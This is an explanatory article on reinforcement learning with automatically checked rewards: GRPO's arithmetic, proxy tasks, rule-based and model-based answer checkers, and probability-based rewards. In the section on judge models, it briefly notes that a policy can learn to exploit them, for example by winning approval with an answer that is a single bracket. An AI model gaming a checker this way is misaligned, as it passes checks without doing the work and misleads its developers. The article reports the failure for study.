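# Converting open-ended tasks into checkable proxy tasks for reinforcement learning

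## Rewarding a model by an automatic check

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after the model has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text. A few lines of code can score a sum by comparing the final number with a stored answer, or score a piece of software by running it on test inputs. But most of the work people want from a language model, such as market reports, legal advice or short stories, has many acceptable versions and no agreed rule for scoring them automatically. To improve a model at these open-ended tasks, developers often train it on a different, checkable task, called a proxy task, and hope that it gets better at the original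 one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, scores responses with a second model, the reward model, which learns from people's preferences between responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a checker, a program that tests whether a response is correct, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them school and competition mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with a constraint that a program can test. A correct response received 10 points and any other response 0, minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The 8-billion-parameter version's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

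Those gains were modest, but the method spread quickly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the method now underlies most openly released reasoning models. A large part of its appeal is that it scales. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a model graded by people gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, and harder tasks need graders who are harder to find. With an automatic check, computing power becomes the main limit.

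### One training step

For example, the model in training, called the policy, writes eight separate attempts at a mathematics problem. The attempts differ because the policy chooses each word partly by chance. The checker extracts the final answer from each attempt, compares it with the reference answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the attempts that passed more probable and those that failed less probable.

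How large the adjustment should be for each attempt depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on an extra network, about as large as the policy itself, to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average score of the group as the yardstick. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

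advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the step that corrected it.

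If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for each attempt and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with 0-or-1 rewards, the update from one prompt equals the difference between the average directions of the passing and the failing attempts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. That standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G for k passes in a group of G, and it is largest when half the attempts pass.

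| Passes in eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Multiplier on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G attempts will be unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when p is one half and about 66% when p is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which a small Llama model's success rate over 64 attempts had been recorded. At eight attempts per prompt, 44% of the problems would produce unanimous groups, which give no signal. At 64 attempts, 17% still would. These figures describe one fixed model, and the problems that give no signal would differ for a stronger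 or weaker one.

Developers therefore select proxy tasks that are of middling difficulty for the particular policy. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the startups that sell them training tasks, and several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This request is understandable because, at a 2% pass rate, all the attempts in a group of eight fail 85% of the time and provide no training signal, while a group of 64 contains at least one success nearly three times in four. A developer might drop a task once the policy passes about 70% of the time. Tasks with a pass rate of zero can become useful after the policy has improved on easier ones, though a zero may also mean that the task is impossible as written. Wasting tasks is expensive, since the interviewees put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and an estimate that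 Barber and Denain cite puts the computing cost of training on it at about $2,400. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) observes that designers of school examinations face the same issue, because a question that every pupil gets right, or every pupil gets wrong, does not help tell pupils apart.

The group-relative formula gives no learning signal when every response in a group gets the same reward, but other reinforcement learning formulas can. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the formula with a fixed +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, so even a group of eight failures pushes the policy away from the responses it tried. But eight failures show only what to avoid, which is much weaker guidance than a single success when a right answer is one among millions of possible responses.

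### Why checking can be easier than solving

RLVR depends on a checker that takes less effort to run or is more reliable than the policy it trains. Many tasks have such a checker, and the AI researcher Jason Wei collects examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a sudoku takes many trials, but checking a finished grid takes only a glance along the rows, columns and boxes. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can soon tell whether it works. Some tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, means adding them again. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay did, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but testing it would take years.

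In principle, a checker can also be used to solve a task, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses this observation to argue that the gap between checking and solving is the amount of search required. RLVR runs a similar search, except that each success changes the policy and makes the next success more likely. When the checker is only an approximate judgement of quality, as it is for most writing, passing no longer guarantees that a particular output is good, though selecting by that judgement still raises the expected quality.

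*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three language models solve open-ended problems in frontier mathematics with how well they check solutions. Each model wrote solutions and then graded its own solutions step by step, with human annotators as the standard. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. But a grader that approved every step without reading it would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were correct, so its score would equal the solving rate. The models' grading is therefore evidence of checking skill only to the extent that it exceeds that rate.

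More importantly, Wei observes that people can create the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. Someone who cannot solve a competition problem will struggle to mark it, but an answer key makes marking trivial. Similarly, running code against a good set of tests is quicker and less tedious than reading it for errors. Once someone has found the answer or written the tests, the checker can score any number of attempts.

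From this Wei draws what he calls "verifier's law": how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth);
- checking one solution takes seconds (speed);
- many solutions can go through the check at once (scalability);
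- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely (low noise);
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond separating right from wrong (continuous reward).

Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a similar list of conditions for a model to "practice" a task. The model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each.

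"Law" is a strong word for this. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that those benchmarks were easy to check. But he also notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The policy must also solve a problem at least occasionally, because if every attempt in a group scores zero, the policy learns nothing from that group, even with a perfect checker. Wei's fifth condition partly addresses this, since a graded score can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

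### Ways of being hard to check

It is tempting to equate checkable tasks with tasks that have one right answer. Toner separates the two with a pair of examples. Whether a given reaction pathway will produce a given substance is a question with a definite answer, and finding it out takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single correct version, yet a reader can quickly see whether a proposed poem obeys them. The poem is much the better candidate for RLVR. (Obeying the constraints does not make it a good poem.)

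The chemistry question is hard to check because the check is expensive, and Wei's diet is hard to check because the check is slow. Many business decisions are also slow to check. After six months, we can see whether the predictions in a strategy memo came true, but a training run cannot wait that long for each score. Other tasks are hard to check because people disagree about what a good result would be, and more money or time would not resolve the disagreement.

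*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) states this last distinction mathematically. For a prompt X and desired output Y, a task's "reliability ceiling" is the fraction of the uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes, or I(X;Y)/H(Y). Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, as when a doctor needs another test before making a diagnosis, and supplying that information removes it. The rest comes from matters of taste that have no fixed value, and it can't be removed. Creative writing and open-ended advice have this permanent uncertainty, while arithmetic and formal proofs have neither kind. For computer code, Majumdar counts all outputs that do the required job as the same output. Without this step, Toner's poem would seem to have a low ceiling, since many different poems would do.

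How a developer builds a proxy depends on why the task is hard to check. If the check is expensive, the developer can pay for it once and store the result. If it is slow, the developer can use old cases whose outcomes are already known. Neither remedy works when people disagree about taste, so the developer has to choose a part of the task that they agree on and score only that.

Other tasks look uncheckable because nobody has yet seen a decent attempt. In August 2026 a researcher asked 12 language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code reproducing an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In that experiment two programs argue about which digit an image shows, one for the true digit and one for a false one. They take turns revealing a total of six pixels to a small judge network, which picks the winner. Each model made three attempts at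 the code. The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct implementation and counted how many each attempt met.

When attempts were judged only as successes or failures, almost all of those before GPT-5 failed, and the ability then seemed to appear suddenly. Counting how many of the 14 requirements each attempt met shows improvement from GPT-3.5 onward. GPT-3's code went wrong early. GPT-4 Turbo filled the difficult parts with placeholders. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the lying debater's turns, which turned the contest into cooperation. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts substantially reproduced the experiment. The researcher argues that the task would have seemed unfit for RLVR in 2023, because a checker would have found almost no difference between attempts, whereas the same requirements later separated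 better attempts from worse ones.

The point fits the GRPO formula well. Under pass/fail scoring, eight failed attempts all score zero and produce no update, but scoring them by how many requirements they meet, say three, five or six, gives different scores that the policy can learn from. The experiment is narrow evidence about open-ended work in general because it covers one task and relies on one person's list of requirements. The task was also to rebuild something that a published paper had already described, so there was little doubt about what counted as a correct result, whereas a novelist and an editor may not be able to agree on 14 requirements for a novel.

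### What a conversion is, and three ways it can fail

A conversion starts from a real task and a measure of quality, Q, that is difficult or perhaps impossible to compute. The developer replaces the task with a proxy task and Q with a checker, V, that a computer can run on every attempt. Training then raises the average value of V, and the developer hopes that Q rises with it. Suppose the real task is to write research reports for a client, and the proxy is a large set of short factual questions with stored answers. V is 1 when the model's answer matches the stored one. Q is whatever makes a report useful to the client, and it is not used in training.

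The checker may misjudge an answer to the proxy task. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a program that compares the two strings may reject a correct answer, which is a false reject. Rewarding a wrong answer is a false accept. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false accepts, so the checker's errors can become part of the model's behavior. What counts as an error depends on what the developer meant to reward. Accepting a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false accept only if the developer meant to reward the reasoning too.

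Even if the checker makes no mistakes, there can be a coverage gap, which is the part of the real task that the proxy doesn't test. For example, if the real task is writing a report and the proxy is answering short factual questions, the proxy doesn't test whether the model puts the important finding first, leaves out what the client already knows, or says when the evidence is weak. Training on the proxy doesn't reward the model for improving at any of these, and it may get worse at them without any change in its score.

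Even when the proxy and the real task call for the same skill, what the model learns from the proxy may not transfer. For example, a model may get better at recalling facts in answer to short questions but make as many factual mistakes in its reports as before. Toner considers how far such gains spread to be one of two large open questions about AI progress, along with how many new areas can be graded automatically. She sees some reason for optimism because reasoning models seem to have picked up habits from mathematics and code that should be useful almost anywhere, such as going back after noticing a mistake or breaking a problem into pieces. The results in *Tulu 3* were less encouraging. Some training runs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score to as high as 89.4%, but those models tended to do worse on other tests, and for the version the developers kept, the average over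 all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Failed transfer is harder to detect when the real task is writing a client's report, because detecting it requires measuring Q, which was so hard to measure that the developer built the proxy.

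## Comparing a free-form answer with a reference answer

To train a model to reason better about physics, finance or law, a developer can collect questions from those fields that already have short written answers. The hard part is deciding whether the model's answer agrees with the reference answer. For example, "4.9 J" and "4.9 N·m" describe the same amount of work, but an exact string comparison would treat them as different answers.

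Developers have tried using either written rules or a second language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. They have also tried skipping the comparison and instead measuring the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning.

### Matching by rule

A rule checker usually extracts the policy's final answer from a box or tag specified in the prompt, then removes stray spaces and formatting commands before comparing it with the reference. Simple checkers compare the two as text, while better ones parse them as mathematical expressions, so that 8/5 matches 1.6.

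Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three widely used rule checkers classify answers correctly. They collected models' answers to questions from four mathematics training sets and a general set covering fields such as physics and finance. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 0.98 throughout. Recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, was much lower on the general set than on the mathematics sets.

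| Rule checker | Recall, four mathematics sets | Recall, general set |
|---|---|---|
| VERL (text matching) | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.47 |

A rule checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, but outside mathematics it may reject half or more of the right ones. Even in mathematics, a rule checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4. Recall, the share of right answers accepted, also fell as the models giving the answers got stronger. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve and whose answers are complicated to write.

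A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The audit also found a rare case of a rule-based checker accepting wrong answers. One configuration passed answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

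For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in Big-Math, a large mathematics collection, four times, and kept 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. They then had two language models recheck these answers, and counted an answer as correct only if both models marked it correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake. The most common reason that correct answers were wrongly rejected was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

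That figure is compatible with a recall of 0.9, even though it sounds much worse. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the checker rejects 60 of those answers along with all 100 wrong ones. The checker's recall is 93%, yet 60 of its 160 rejections, or 37.5%, are mistakes. A better model gives fewer wrong answers to reject, so mistakes make up a larger share of the rejections.

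### Asking a model whether two answers agree

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to compare answers. They started with about 5 million instructions gathered from websites, retrieved human-written answers from the original pages, and used Google's Gemini models to select questions with a clear short answer. Gemini then attempted each question eight times, and they dropped the questions it always or never got right, leaving about 230,000. They trained this 1.5-billion-parameter checker on Gemini's attempts and its verdicts on them. The checker reads the question, the reference and the policy's answer, writes out some reasoning, and ends with true or false. It accepts "4.9 N·m" when the reference is "4.9 J". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), by Su and colleagues, also used a separate language model as the checker.

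The trained checker agreed with Gemini on 78.7% of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, and a rule checker agreed on 22.2%. Because the test covers only answers judged correct, it measures false rejects but not false accepts. It also favors the trained checker, which learned from Gemini's verdicts. The 22.2% is specific to this sample. The rule checker was built on Math-Verify, which had a recall of 0.47 in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' test on questions from the same collection.

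Judge models sometimes accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a false-accept rate of 33.6% and a false-reject rate of 16.2% for one judge model, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule checker. Some judges will approve an answer that is just a single bracket, and a policy can learn this during training.

One compromise is to apply the rules first and have a model check only the answers they reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a mathematics set with and without this second check. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone and to 57.3 with the combination, which took about a quarter more training time. The gap between the two methods was wider on the general question set, where rules miss more correct answers. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level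 science questions, rose from 36.4 to 41.4 with rules and to 45.0 when Ma and colleagues' checker reviewed the rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues' version added 2.6 to 2.8 points over rules and took 6% more time per step. They note that nobody has reported how often its small model accepts wrong answers.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.05% across four benchmarks, higher than that of earlier rule-based, model-based and tool-using checkers. It also addresses a weakness of trained checkers, which is that developers can't read or edit the standard for equivalence stored in the model's weights.

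### Using the policy's own probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, did away with the comparison. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the training program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would have gone. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to that text:

R = π(y* | x, z)

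Here x is the question, z the reasoning, y* the reference answer and π the policy's probability.

Suppose after a certain chain of reasoning the policy would write "7" 60% of the time, and the reference is 7. An exact-match checker would return 1 on 60% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree would return 0.6 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to sample, so the training signal is less noisy. Zhou and colleagues prove that when exactly one string counts as correct, the two methods give the same update on average, and VeriFree's update has equal or lower variance.

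The update also makes the reference answer more probable after that reasoning, in proportion to R. Two earlier methods did this at full strength no matter how bad the reasoning was. If the reasoning concluded that there were 7 apples and the reference answer was 6, these methods still trained the policy to write "6" after it. VeriFree does this only very weakly, because the policy assigns "6" a low probability at that point.

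VeriFree has trouble with longer references. The probability a language model gives a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the product is about 0.008. One unlikely token can bring the reward close to zero, and a long answer is likely to contain one. Zhou and colleagues kept only the roughly 61,000 questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens.

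Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, took the mean instead:

r = (1/|y*|) × Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and |y*| the number of tokens. The same three tokens now score 0.60. If the third probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, perhaps because the policy is a little more open to a synonym, the product becomes five times as large while the mean moves only from 0.60 to 0.62. When Yu and colleagues put the product back into their own training setup, which had no limit on answer length, the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

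They also correct for references that are easy to guess without reasoning. They compute r′, the score of the reference when the policy has done no reasoning, and use r − r′, clipped to between 0 and 1, as the reward, so the policy earns credit only for what the reasoning added.

Averaging the word probabilities can give a high score to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the reference is "The defendant is not liable" and a chain of reasoning concludes the opposite. The policy may give "not" a probability of 0.01 and every other word 0.95, for a mean of 0.76. A chain that reaches the right conclusion might score 0.95, so the two chains are still ranked correctly and a group-relative method can use that ranking. But the gap shrinks as the reference gets longer, because one decisive word counts for less among many predictable ones.

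To test the reward directly, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 50 general questions. They then computed the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring would get 0.5. The rule checker got 0.61 and Ma and colleagues' checker 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi put RLPR's own score at about 0.90. RLPR's lead is large, though 50 questions is a small sample. For a checker with no false accepts, the ROC-AUC is (1 + recall)/2, so the rule checker's 0.61 implies a recall of 22%, almost exactly what Ma and colleagues found.

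VeriFree and RLPR both ignore the answer that the policy actually gave. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring it back. Their reward for an answer a is the probability of the reference a*, averaged over the kinds of reasoning that would lead the policy to write a. In practice they reuse the chains of reasoning s₁, s₂ and so on from the same group of attempts:

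R(a) = Σⱼ π(a | sⱼ) π(a* | sⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ π(a | sⱼ)

In their example, the question is "Is quantum physics deterministic?" and the reference answer is "No". Suppose the group has two chains of reasoning. After the first, which argues that outcomes are random, the policy writes "It is not deterministic" with probability 0.4 and "No" with probability 0.5. After the second, which argues the opposite, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02. The answer "It is not deterministic" then earns (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.02)/0.41, or about 0.49. If "Yes" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.8 after the two chains, it earns about 0.03. The paraphrase gets credit because the reasoning that leads to it also makes "No" likely.

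The method therefore assumes that answers that follow from the same reasoning mean the same thing, which may not be true. For a counting problem whose answer is 14, Xiao and colleagues report rewards of 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost 0 for 94. They present the reward for 13 as graded feedback for a near miss, but it is also a partial false accept because 13 is wrong.

### What training on these rewards achieved

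All four teams trained on versions of the question set from Ma and colleagues' paper and compared their results with that paper's 1.5-billion-parameter checker or with the model trained with it. They also all reported scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. "CER" stands for Conditional Expectation Reward.

| Paper and starting model | Before | Rules | Model checker | VeriFree | RLPR | CER |
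|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-4B (120 steps) | 51.6 | 58.1 | 60.1 | – | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | – | 63.0 | 63.5 | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 42.0 | 62.3 | 63.7 | 58.7 | – | 63.8 |

Scores from different rows are not comparable. The same untrained Qwen3-4B scores from 42.0 to 51.6 depending on who tested it, and that gap is larger than the differences between most methods. Within each row, the paper's own method comes first.

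VeriFree's results vary between papers. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it slightly outperformed the model checker at two of three model sizes and nearly tied with it at the third. In both papers by rival teams, it did worse than plain rule-based checking. The prompt may partly explain the difference. Yu and colleagues found that one choice of template lowered VeriFree's score by 8 points partway through training but made little difference to RLPR.

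The choice of reward also mattered less than one would expect from the error rates. Ma and colleagues' checker recognised more than three times as many right answers as the rules did, but training with it gained only 2 points more on MMLU-Pro and about half a point more on the mathematics tests. Xiao and colleagues also trained with exact text matching, the strictest check, which gained 20.9 points on MMLU-Pro to reach 62.9, while their own method gained 21.8. A policy can apparently learn a lot from the right answers that a strict checker accepts. Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish with an answer in the required form, which a base model often fails to do.

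Averages over more tests favor the probability rewards, by margins that depend on the model. Over seven tests, RLPR beat rules by 3.8 points when training started from Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 1.0 from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7 from the small Gemma 2. Over six tests, Conditional Expectation Reward beat rules by 1.1 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.6 on Qwen3-8B. When the training questions were in mathematics, where rules work best, it did slightly worse than rules. In its most accurate setting, it took 67 hours, compared with 55 for rules.

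These tests mostly use multiple-choice questions or problems with short, definite answers, so they do not measure how much more advice to a client must cover than an answer to a question.

### References that run to paragraphs

A letter or an essay can't sensibly be checked for equivalence to a reference, but one substitute is to measure how much the two overlap. BLEU, a machine translation score, counts how many of the response's words and short phrases also occur in the reference and penalizes responses that are too short. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward in GRPO training for general instructions and reported results competitive with those of a learned reward model.

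That is surprising, because word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. If the reference is "Quantum physics is not deterministic", the false sentence "Quantum physics is deterministic" consists entirely of matching words, while the correct answer "No, outcomes are irreducibly random" shares none. Overlap probably works anyway because long responses to the same request have many chances to match the reference. A response that covers the relevant points tends to use more of the reference's vocabulary than one that goes off topic, and GRPO only needs to rank the attempts in a group.

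RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), a method from January 2026, derives a series of smaller checks, called a reward chain, from the reference answer. Some concern content, such as whether key terms appear, and others concern style. This stops common words from earning credit, but the key terms still come from the reference, so an essay that argues well for a different conclusion would lack many of those terms.

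RLPR's mean can also be computed for a long reference, but the problem of the single decisive word gets worse as the reference gets longer. Rewarding a policy for making ordinary text more probable has become a separate line of research.

### When several different answers are good

Comparing a response with a reference answer works when all the right answers mean the same thing. Suppose the question is how a small bakery could cut its costs, the reference answer is to renegotiate the rent, and the response is to drop the products that lose money. Both may be good advice, but they are not equivalent, so even a perfect equivalence checker would reject the response. The problem is that the reference contains only one of many good answers.

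Probability rewards can be too low when the policy words a correct answer differently from the reference. Suppose the reference answer is "No" and, after sound reasoning, the policy would write "Quantum physics is not deterministic" 70% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. A good equivalence checker would reward at least 80% of such attempts, but VeriFree gives a reward of 0.1 because most of the probability goes to the other wording. Reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion would still score lower, so the policy can learn from the comparison. But equally sound reasoning that makes the reference's phrasing more likely scores higher, so training gradually shifts the policy toward that phrasing. According to Gupta and Joshi, VeriFree avoids the false accepts of judge models but has the false rejects of exact matching.

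Zhou and colleagues tested how much it matters to have only one reference answer per problem. They collected several correct forms of each answer in a set of about 12,000 mathematics problems, and trained a small model with and without the extra forms. The extra forms helped slightly, and the researchers call the single reference "a minor limitation". But every extra form had to pass a rule checker to be included, so the test left out the paraphrases that rules fail to recognise. The test also covered only mathematics, where the alternatives are different ways of writing one answer.

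Conditional Expectation Reward goes further toward solving the problem by giving credit to paraphrases of the reference. In Xiao and colleagues' quantum physics example, 16 attempts produced ten different wordings, and every wording with the right meaning earned some reward. But Xiao and colleagues also prove that the reward, averaged over the policy's answers, equals the average reward from exact matching. If a policy almost never writes the reference word for word, its paraphrases therefore earn very little on average.

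Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that RLPR and similar methods overfit to the reference's wording, and that writing tasks suffer most. They add a bonus to RLPR's reward when the policy's own answer is less probable than the reference, as long as the difference stays within a limit. The limit widens as the policy becomes more confident of the reference. They reason that if the policy assigns both answers a high probability after the same chain of thought, the two probably agree. The formula doesn't compare the answers' meanings, so a wrong answer that the policy is confident in could also earn the bonus.

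Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, *DARL* beat RLPR by 1.3 points on average over six reasoning tests. Nearly all of that gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. On a writing test graded by a judge model, the gain was 3.35 points. This result is more relevant to open-ended work, though it depends on the judge's stylistic biases.

Developers mostly avoid this problem through their choice of questions. Ma and colleagues kept only questions with a clear short answer, and Zhou and colleagues then discarded those whose answers were seven tokens or longer. The remaining law questions can be answered with a fact or a ruling, whereas clients usually want to know what to do. Even on multiple-choice law questions, the benefit was small. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, its MMLU-Pro score rose by 3.2 points in law, compared with 13.8 in mathematics.

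## Rewarding a model for predicting the next words of a text

Training on reference answers requires questions that somebody has already answered, which are in limited supply. Ordinary text is far more plentiful, and a developer can turn any passage into a question by hiding the rest of it after some point. The policy reads the beginning, reasons about what should come next and predicts it, and the hidden words serve as the reference answer.

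In standard pre-training, a language model learns to predict text without reasoning first. Given the words "Electric force grows with charge", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the next token is "size" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and training adjusts the model to make "size" more probable after those words. One pass through the network computes a loss at every position, so a passage of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 training signals. Reinforcement learning can add a reasoning step before the prediction by rewarding whatever reasoning led to a good one, without anyone having written down what the reasoning should be.

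The idea goes back to *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), which trained Mistral 7B, an open model, to write a short thought after every token of a web page. A small extra network controls how much each thought changes the model's prediction. Each thought is rewarded according to how much it raises the log-probability of the next few real tokens above the average for other thoughts at the same place. Without training on either test, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Those gains came from training on mathematical web pages, and training on general web text gave roughly half as much.

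On average, the thoughts hardly improved the prediction of the next token. They helped mainly with difficult tokens, such as the name of the theorem that a proof needs next. Thinking can't help much when the next token is obvious, such as "ing" after "the person is run-".

### An exact match with the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) allowed much longer reasoning and simplified the reward. Their method, Reinforcement Pre-Training, treats predicting a single next token as a complete RLVR problem. The policy writes eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the hidden text and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. If the text continues "size and decreases with distance", then "size" and "size and" both earn 1, while "magnitude" earns 0. GRPO then reinforces the successful chains. Dong and colleagues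 also tried giving partial credit for wrong tokens, which made little difference.

Most tokens are too easy to give any training signal. To find harder ones, a small 1.5-billion-parameter model first reads the corpus, and a program computes the entropy of its prediction at each position:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the 16 likeliest next tokens. If one candidate has 98% and another 2%, the entropy is about 0.1. If five candidates are equally likely, it is about 1.6. Training skips the positions with low entropy.

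The corpus was OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. The policy was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which other developers had already trained to reason. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 positions per step and eight attempts at each, produced about two million chains of reasoning for 256,000 predicted tokens, roughly the length of two novels.

Before training, reasoning made the model's predictions worse. On the easiest of three groups of test positions, it predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly when it answered at once and only 3.3% when it reasoned first. Training raised its accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%, 3.5 points above its original accuracy when answering at once. On MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 68.9 to 71.1, with gains of 5.5 points in mathematics and 6.5 in business, and a drop of 3 in economics.

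The method of choosing hard tokens depends on clean text. *PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Wikipedia, and training collapsed because the attempts in each group either all passed or all failed. Choosing positions at random was more stable. An uncertain token in a worked solution is usually a step that the reader could work out, but on Wikipedia it may be noise that can't be predicted from the earlier text.

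Letting the policy choose which words to hide worked best. It hides a few words of a paragraph, then makes eight attempts to recover them. Its reward for choosing the words is 1 minus the success rate, or 0 if every attempt fails, so a phrase recovered once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875. After 2,000 steps, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base over general and mathematical tests rose from 32.4 to 39.6, compared with 35.4 when a program hid words at random. The score of the largest model trained, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 38.9 to 43.6.

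### The gain in probability

An exact match gives no credit to reasoning that makes the right word more likely but not likely enough. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced it with a graded reward:

r = ln p(next token | text, reasoning) − ln p̄(next token | text)

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy that predicts without reasoning. Suppose the copy gives "size" a probability of 0.2, and after some reasoning the policy gives it 0.4. The reward is ln 0.4 − ln 0.2 = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the reasoning points the wrong way and the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The policy writes 16 chains at each position, and each chain's reward is compared with the group's average. (RLPR subtracts a no-reasoning score in a similar way, but for answers to questions.)

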